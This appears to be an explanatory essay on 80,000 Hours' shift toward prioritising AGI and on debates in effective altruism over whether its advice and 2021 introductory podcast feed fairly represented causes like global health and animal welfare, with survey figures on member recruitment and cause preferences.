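Niel Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, announced on 20 March that the organisation would put its active effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. The staff now thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier, and wanted to act before governments and companies had settled on laws and norms. 80,000 Hours would keep its existing articles online, but would do little or no research into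 careers unrelated to AI and would set a higher bar for listing such jobs. Work on biosecurity still qualified where it would help in a world with advanced AI. The staff called the change a bet that might fail, and planned to work out which signs would show this.

Rockwell's comment, which scored 185 votes against 228 for the announcement, called the new direction valuable but said Rockwell was "deeply saddened" to lose the old organisation. Rockwell wanted the staff to launch the AI work under another name and keep at least a small version of the broad service, because newer groups could not quickly replace thirteen years of refinement and trust. Another argument was that if AGI was five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work immediately, whether or not they believed the forecast. Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours replied that the organisation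 had considered a separate website and might still build one. But it had to decide how to use its existing staff and site, and the site did not reflect how urgent the staff thought AI was.

The commenter zdgroff objected despite working full-time on AI and being mostly persuaded by longtermism. The commenter wrote that timelines had shortened, but that the case for AGI as an existential risk had not obviously become stronger. Ranking such risks above global health or animal welfare might also require "fanatical" reasoning, which lets a small probability of an astronomically large benefit outweigh everything else. Given that uncertainty, zdgroff thought an organisation that attracts people through a general wish to do good should not commit so heavily to one cause. Arden Koehler, by then head of the organisation's web team, replied that the risks were high enough to justify the priority without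 fanaticism, though perhaps some concern for future people was still needed.

Other commenters argued over whether concern for future people was needed to justify putting AI safety first. One pointed out that people can object to being killed in the next few years without holding any philosophy about the far future. Michael Dickens agreed, but thought that ranking existential risk above all other causes probably required longtermism or something like it, because work against factory farming looked much more cost-effective in the near term. Greg Colbourn disagreed, guessing that campaigning for a pause in AI development might buy a year of healthy life for about a dollar. His estimate assumes that a campaign costing a few billion dollars a year would delay catastrophe, and he gave no evidence for this in the exchange.

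Oscar Howie of the Centre for Effective Altruism said that he and his colleagues might disagree with some particulars but supported changing course in response to new information. He said the Centre would keep promoting the movement's principles rather than any single cause, and could help fill some of the gaps it saw. Noah Birnbaum, who helped run the University of Chicago group, expected to stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice. He and other organisers had already felt uncomfortable presenting it as a service for every kind of effective altruist career. Neel Nanda considered the open focus on AI a substantial improvement on that presentation, since people could now make an informed choice.

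### How the objections stand in 2026

80,000 Hours revised its ranking in June 2025 to match its new strategy. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) put AI-enabled power grabs near the top. In such a power grab, a small group or an authoritarian leader would use AI to take and keep extraordinary power. Shah's 90% estimate had not covered this kind of danger, so a reader who fully shared his optimism in 2019 would still have another risk to consider. The staff also took effective altruism, institutional decision-making and priorities research off the list, because these are ways of working on problems and are hard to rank against the problems themselves.

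80,000 Hours' 2026 list of problems puts power-seeking AI first, followed by extreme concentration of power and engineered pandemics. Factory farming, global health and climate change are further down, though the site menu still includes all three among its "core problems". Staff no longer actively investigate issues unrelated to advanced AI and warn that their views on those issues will probably go out of date. Their comparison of AI with global health therefore relies increasingly on new research about AI and old research about global health.

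EarlyVelcro's objection about timing has held up the least well. AI has progressed even faster than 80,000 Hours' staff expected in 2016, as its career guide says, and "brittle tricks" is no longer a fair description of what deep learning can do. AGI by 2030 is still a forecast, but someone who chose a career in 2019 can expect to work into the late 2050s, so the objection held for them only if advanced AI would take most of four decades to arrive.

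Faster AI progress also changes how much the case for putting AI safety first depends on future people. 80,000 Hours describes how its ranking might change if it gave up some of its assumptions.

| What a reader rejects | Likely effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI soon, the focus on existential and catastrophic risks, the weight on future generations, and openness to very uncertain work | AI stands out less, and factory farming and global health rise |
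| All of these, and moral concern for animals and other non-humans | Global health might come first |
| Concern for future generations and non-humans, while still expecting transformative AGI as soon as 2030 | AI and biological risks plausibly stay at the top |

The last row shows the important change since 2019, when the key ideas page based its case on the enormous number of people who might live later. If AI could kill or disempower people within a few years, near-termists have to consider it too. This argument still depends on the danger being real and on extra workers being able to reduce it, which Dickens and Colbourn disagreed about. More capable systems are weak evidence about whether safety research works, and no evidence about how much future people matter morally. Rapid progress may make some of that research less useful, since a student who starts a doctorate now has less time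 to affect the outcome.

The claim that AI is neglected also needs rechecking, because a technology that advances this fast attracts people. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work to reduce AI risks, far fewer than work on climate change or global health. It estimates that about 1,000 of them work on alignment and control, research to keep AI systems doing what people intend, and that many other AI risks have tens of people working on them. The field is still small on these figures, though the staff's reasoning implies that each new recruit to its busier parts will add less than the one before.

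## Whether an introduction to effective altruism should represent all its causes

Even if 80,000 Hours is right to rank AI first, it could be a poor introduction to a movement whose members disagree about the ranking. Critics often wanted it to be "neutral" or "impartial" between causes, but people meant several different things by these words.

Cause neutrality means choosing a cause on an unbiased estimate of how much good it does, and being ready to change when the evidence changes. In an example from the EA Forum's reference entry on the term, someone who values everyone's welfare equally should not fund dementia research just because a relative had dementia, if other work would help people more. Critics of 80,000 Hours usually used "cause impartiality" to mean serving people equally well whichever cause they choose, although the Forum's entry treats it as a synonym for cause neutrality.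 Representation means giving each cause space in proportion to its support among members.

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, covered only global poverty. Its staff are cause-neutral if they would switch to another cause on good enough evidence, even though they have little to offer a donor who wants to help chickens and do not try to represent the movement. GiveWell still brings in many people. In *EA Survey 2019*, Moss reported that more than 40% of respondents to the movement's annual survey called it important in getting them involved, against just under half for 80,000 Hours. Narrowness alone can't have been the problem, since the people who complained about 80,000 Hours did not ask GiveWell to cover animals or AI. Presumably this was because visitors can see at once what GiveWell does.

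### How many people found the movement through 80,000 Hours

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* found that 9% of respondents who joined effective altruism in 2016 first heard of it from 80,000 Hours. The share was 13% for those who joined in 2017 and 25% for those who joined in 2018, which made 80,000 Hours the largest single source of new members. The 2018 group was small because the survey took place partway through the year.

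The 17% figure that became common in later arguments covers only people who joined in 2018 and 2019, though critics in 2021 quoted it as a share of everyone who took the survey. Among all respondents, the share was 9.6% in 2019, 12.8% in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* and 13.5% in *EA Survey 2022*.

| Survey | All respondents | Recent joiners |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8% | 25% (joined in 2018) |
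| 2019 | 9.6% | 17% (joined in 2018 or 2019) |
| 2020 | 12.8% | 16.5% (joined in 2020) |
| 2022 | 13.5% | |

The fall from 25% to 17% may be partly due to the survey team changing the list of possible answers in 2019. On either figure, a large minority of newcomers found the movement through an organisation with a strong view about causes. Some had not been looking for a movement. Of the 92 people who told Moss how they came across 80,000 Hours, 23% had searched for something like "careers that do the most good".

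In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours suggested that bringing so many people into effective altruism might be a major benefit not included in its count of plan changes, and added that it had made the movement more longtermist. A year later, it said that one of its mistakes was not focusing enough on how it affected the movement's culture. The staff had thought that filling key jobs mattered more and that other organisations were better placed to guide the community. They had also worried that focusing on existing members would make useful outsiders feel unwelcome. They now found it plausible that the cultural effects would matter more in the long run than the career changes they had been counting.

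### Sam Hilton and Benjamin Todd

Sam Hilton, a former organiser of local groups who posts as weeatquince, described some of these effects in April 2020, in reply to Todd's post on what 80,000 Hours would and would not provide. One person had told him that they had stopped taking part because the movement seemed to be all about the long-term future, and cited 80,000 Hours as evidence. Another had "pretended to be super interested in AI" to get career coaching. Hilton himself had felt that his coach at 80,000 Hours had a hidden agenda to push him toward AI. He had also heard complaints of a bait and switch, in which effective altruists offer to help people work out how to do good but have already decided on the answer. Hilton acknowledged that these were a few cases from some years earlier, but his comment scored 81 votes, the most in the thread.

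Todd sympathised with people who felt misled, and said this was one reason the key ideas page was so open about longtermism. But he did not want 80,000 Hours to be impartial between causes. A broader service might attract more people, but staff would spend more time on work they thought did far less good. Readers would also lose the ranking of causes, which he considered one of the most informative parts of the advice. And if staff promoted causes they did not consider top priorities, readers would reasonably misjudge what the staff valued, which is how a bait and switch starts. Todd preferred that advice on global poverty come from people who put it first, and advice on animals from animal advocates.

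Hilton replied that most civil servants have political views and still give ministers impartial advice. He said that staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and organisers of local groups also had favourite causes but ran events for everyone. He thought advisers should be open about their own priorities and keep them separate from their advice. In his coaching he mostly asked questions, and he asked permission before offering an opinion. When people's values differed from his, he asked how much they cared about one human, 100 pigs or humans a century from now, and based a plan on their answers.

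The civil service shows that people can hold a ranking and still serve someone who rejects it, but not that 80,000 Hours ought to. A civil servant works for a minister whose aims the voters have had some chance to judge. 80,000 Hours chose its own aims, and Todd said its central duty was to the people whose lives it was trying to improve. Advisers who mean to be impartial are also limited by what they know. Michelle Hutchinson, one of the advisers, thought that she and her colleagues had been too prescriptive. But she could help people more in some fields than others, and they might take her knowledge of pandemics as a sign that she wanted them to work on pandemics. CEA did not find impartiality easy either. Its head from 2019 to 2023 later wrote, in *CEA’s Approach to Moderation and Content Curation*, that probably no version would please everyone.

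By the end of the exchange, Hilton and Todd agreed that they differed mainly over how to weigh a more inclusive movement against greater impact in a few areas. Hilton was less certain of any ranking, so he saw less to lose from breadth. He also withdrew his remark that 80,000 Hours had clearly been doing something wrong, calling it too harsh. Todd conceded that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented itself as a more general source of advice than it was. He thought the problem came from mixing two strategies, following the movement's views and following one's own, and that an organisation could pick either if it was clear about the choice. He cited GiveWell as a narrow organisation that the movement had managed to work around.

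The comparison with GiveWell works only if people can tell what 80,000 Hours is for. Michael St Jules pointed out that 80,000 Hours promised help with "the world's most pressing problems" on its front page without mentioning longtermism. NunoSempere suggested a new name, just as the Effective Altruism Foundation had recently become the Center on Long-Term Risk. St Jules thought renaming would probably cost too much, and worried that even a more accurate description would turn away people who could benefit. His worry was reasonable, since the medical student who moved from global health into biosecurity might never have applied for advice if 80,000 Hours had been clear about its longtermism. Todd's solution to the bait and switch was to be open, but this could turn away some of the people the organisation most wanted.

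Peter Hurford thought the biggest problem was that nobody else was introducing people to effective altruism on a large scale. He thought 80,000 Hours' focus on longtermism would cause much less trouble if people had other good ways into the movement.

### The podcast feed of April 2021

A year later, on 15 April, 80000_Hours (2021) announced its own introduction in *Launching a new resource*. "Effective Altruism: An Introduction" was a podcast feed of ten existing episodes chosen by Wiblin and his colleague Keiran Harris. No episode dealt specifically with animal welfare or global development, though Wiblin and Harris said that the first interview, with Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, covered both. They explained that they wanted to show a way of thinking rather than particular causes. In a short opening episode, Wiblin told listeners that the selection leaned toward longtermism and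 recommended other interviews on global health and farm animals.

Brian Tan asked 80,000 Hours to add one episode on each missing cause, for a total of twelve episodes. His comment received 94 votes, twice as many as the announcement. He was broadly sympathetic to longtermism, but he estimated that the feed was about 95% longtermist and feared that newcomers who did not share that view would think the movement was not for them.

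Gregory Lewis, also a longtermist, compared the staff's reasons with their choices. He noted that the Karnofsky interview covered AI and longtermism at least as fully as animals and global health, yet Wiblin and Harris had included separate episodes on longtermism and AI. They had chosen an interview with David Denkenberger to illustrate entrepreneurship and independent thinking, but his project, feeding people after a global catastrophe, was also longtermist.

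Neel Nanda said the staff should either label the feed clearly as longtermist or represent the movement as a whole. He doubted that a caveat at the start was enough, because a newcomer might forget it after ten long interviews, conclude that effective altruists cared about "weird, abstract things" rather than present suffering, and lose interest. But he also thought it would be disingenuous for 80,000 Hours to give a lot of time to causes it had deliberately given lower priority.

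Michael Plant set out the fullest argument against the title:

1. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and they can try to benefit three groups: future lives, humans in the near term, and animals.
2. Each group is the priority of a substantial share of sincere and thoughtful members.
3. An introduction to a subject should present the main positions in their strongest form, including those its maker rejects.
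4. This feed dealt almost entirely with efforts to benefit future lives.
5. It was therefore not an introduction to effective altruism, and needed a different title.

He compared the introduction to a course on political ideologies that skimmed over conservatism and liberalism and spent most of its time on the merits of socialism. "Effective longtermism: an introduction" would have been a more accurate name.

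Plant also proposed, more ambitiously, that 80,000 Hours take on a role like "public service broadcasting" and try to be impartial, inclusive and informative. It had become the main source of introductory material, and he thought members of a cooperative movement should divide the work rather than duplicate it. He regretted that Probably Good had needed to fill the gap, though he did not expect 80,000 Hours to change course. This proposal needs a much stronger justification than the complaint about the title, which renaming would have answered without changing any episodes. The broadcasting role would mean staff had to keep working on causes they ranked lower, which brings back Todd's objection about the resources required.

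### Whether to judge causes by their merits or their following

Rob Bensinger, who disclosed that he was a longtermist, objected to Plant's three groups. He thought they owed a lot to the movement's history, and that someone could just as well divide altruism into creating good experiences and preventing bad ones, then demand equal time for both. If a movement had once taken nationalism seriously and later found it mistaken, he argued, nobody would want its introductions to keep giving nationalism equal space. Lewis answered that this analogy would matter only if effective altruists had moved on from global health, which they had not. He would have defended a substantial tilt toward longtermism, because many of the most engaged members had become longtermists, but he thought this feed tilted much further. Lewis's answer to the analogy seems right, because Plant's argument requires only that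 the movement still disagrees about causes, however they are divided.

Bensinger welcomed arguments for changing the feed on the grounds that longtermism was false, or that newcomers would make worse decisions without hearing a particular point. He did not accept that a cause's popularity among members was a reason for the staff to cover it. He preferred several introductions, each with a coherent view, to one designed by committee. Tan replied that hardly anyone could match the reach of 80,000 Hours. Plant saw good reasons to make room for allies, since people cooperate more readily with those who include them. He suggested that advisers could say what they believed and send anyone who disagreed to a friend.

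Ryan Carey argued more strongly for choosing causes on merit. He thought that a movement for setting priorities should be having an existential crisis by the time it starts choosing them by vote. Listeners' attention is limited, and he compared adding episodes because members liked a cause to funding guide dogs because donors like guide dogs. An anonymous critic replied that people who give to guide dogs are usually not trying to do the most good, whereas near-termists are, but reach a different answer because they start from different assumptions. Carey had listed several prominent longtermists as the most accomplished experts, but the critic saw no evidence that any of them would keep global health out of an introduction. Denise Melchin doubted that global priorities research was old enough to have experts in the usual sense. Carey also noted that highly engaged members favoured AI and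 other longtermist causes over global poverty by four to one. Tan replied that even this ratio left room for one or two episodes in ten on global poverty.

Aaron Gertler, who sent out the effective altruism newsletter, wanted the movement's material to be balanced overall but did not think every item needed to be. For example, Giving What We Can mostly explained effective altruism through global development, and some issues of his newsletter were mostly about AI. He would have worried if *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's introductory book, had never mentioned animals, because such a book could dominate the public's view of the movement, but he didn't think a collection of old podcast episodes could. As some evidence for this, Moss found few mentions of the podcast among people who had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours, and suggested that it mattered more to people who already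 knew about effective altruism. But Wiblin and Harris had made this collection partly for newcomers, so its audience may have been different.

The argument about deference led to one about why so many engaged members had become longtermists. The anonymous critic suspected a mixture of good arguments and incentives. The incentives the critic listed included grants that went mostly to longtermist projects, funding for local groups that depended on how many people took priority jobs, and a leaders' forum that disproportionately invited people from longtermist organisations. Carey replied that many of the people who set these incentives, including Karnofsky, had once worked on short-term causes and had changed their minds. Gertler corrected another of the critic's examples. CEA had left global poverty off a reading list on its front page, but far more visitors clicked a different link, to an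 article that featured global poverty prominently.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* fits either explanation. It found that 42% of respondents had changed cause since joining. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% toward the long-term future. After adjustment for other differences, people who had received coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future (95% confidence interval 7 to 23). But 80,000 Hours gave preference to applicants who suited its priority paths, so the gap may partly reflect whom it chose to coach. A questionnaire of this kind also cannot distinguish people who found the arguments convincing from people who followed the jobs and grants.

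### Four ways to count support for global poverty

In the feed's opening episode, Wiblin had tried to show the range of opinion by quoting the same survey, in which 22% of respondents thought global poverty should be a top priority, 16% climate change and 11% AI. The commenter Khorton objected that about 62% had put global poverty at or near the top. Neil Dullaghan, who had written up the results, then added two more figures.

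| What the figure counts | Share for global poverty |
|---|---|
| Rated it the top priority and gave no other cause that rating | 5.5% |
| Rated it the top priority, alone or with others | 22% |
| Chose it when they had to pick one of five broad areas | 32% |
| Rated it the top priority or near the top | 62% |

The 22% who rated global poverty as the top priority were 476 of 2,164 people. Dullaghan said that 356 of them had also rated another cause as the top priority, which leaves 120 (5.5%) who chose only global poverty. This is hard to reconcile with the published results, in which Rethink Priorities counted only 278 people with more than one top priority across all causes. On that count, at least 198 people (about 9%) must have chosen only global poverty.

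The share rises to 32% in the forced choice partly because people who had not called any cause the top priority now had to pick one. Supporters of causes missing from the shorter list also had to choose a different one, and global poverty was the most common choice among those who favoured mental health.

The forced choice also changed which cause came first. In the ratings, people concerned with the long-term future could split their support among AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, so global poverty was the most popular single cause. The forced choice combined these causes into one option, which won by 41% to 32%. Wiblin's comparison of 22% with 11% therefore made longtermism look much less popular than it was.

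Dividing ten episodes in proportion to members' views would require the forced-choice results, because only those shares add up to 100%. The split would be about four episodes on the long-term future and three on global poverty. It would still depend on whose views were counted, since more engaged respondents leaned further toward the long-term future.

### What changed

The day after the launch, 80000_Hours promised a second feed on a wider range of problems, which the staff had already planned to make later. On 21 April Wiblin and Harris said they would also record a new interview for the original feed, with someone who favoured better-evidenced work or more immediate benefits. They thought their existing interviews on animals and development were unsuitable because the guests had not argued for putting those causes ahead of the long-term future. Plant objected that the feed would still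 cover only the staff's preferred problems. The staff explained that, after two replacements, the feed would contain little about any particular problem, including AI. Plant thought this "pretty good", but would rather they had consulted him beforehand. Bensinger thought it would be sad if they were making the changes for symbolic reasons.

In July, Wiblin and Harris (2021) released the new interview, *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. Berger, of Open Philanthropy, made the case for improving the world today in identifiable ways and discussed which arguments for longtermism he found most and least convincing. The interview should have satisfied both Bensinger and Plant, since newcomers would hear an argument against the staff's priorities from someone who believed it.

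*Launching 'Effective Altruism: Ten Global Problems'* (80000_Hours, 2021) announced the second feed on 6 October. The feed included Rachel Glennerster on global poverty, Lewis Bollard on factory farming and Persis Eskander on wild animal suffering, along with episodes on AI, climate change, journalism and criminal justice reform. Harris and Wiblin said they would promote the two feeds similarly. They had also added the Berger interview to the original feed, and another in which Ajeya Cotra discussed how to divide resources between different worldviews.

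The podcast continued to cover near-termist causes even after the 2025 shift toward AGI. *Village gossip, pesticide bans, and gene drives* (80000_Hours, 2026), released in April, is a compilation of 17 experts on the future of global health. The original feed kept the title that Plant had objected to. Its web page, 80,000 Hours' *Effective Altruism: An Introduction*, now directs people who want less longtermism to other introductions, including *Doing Good Better* and an online course by the philosopher Peter Singer.
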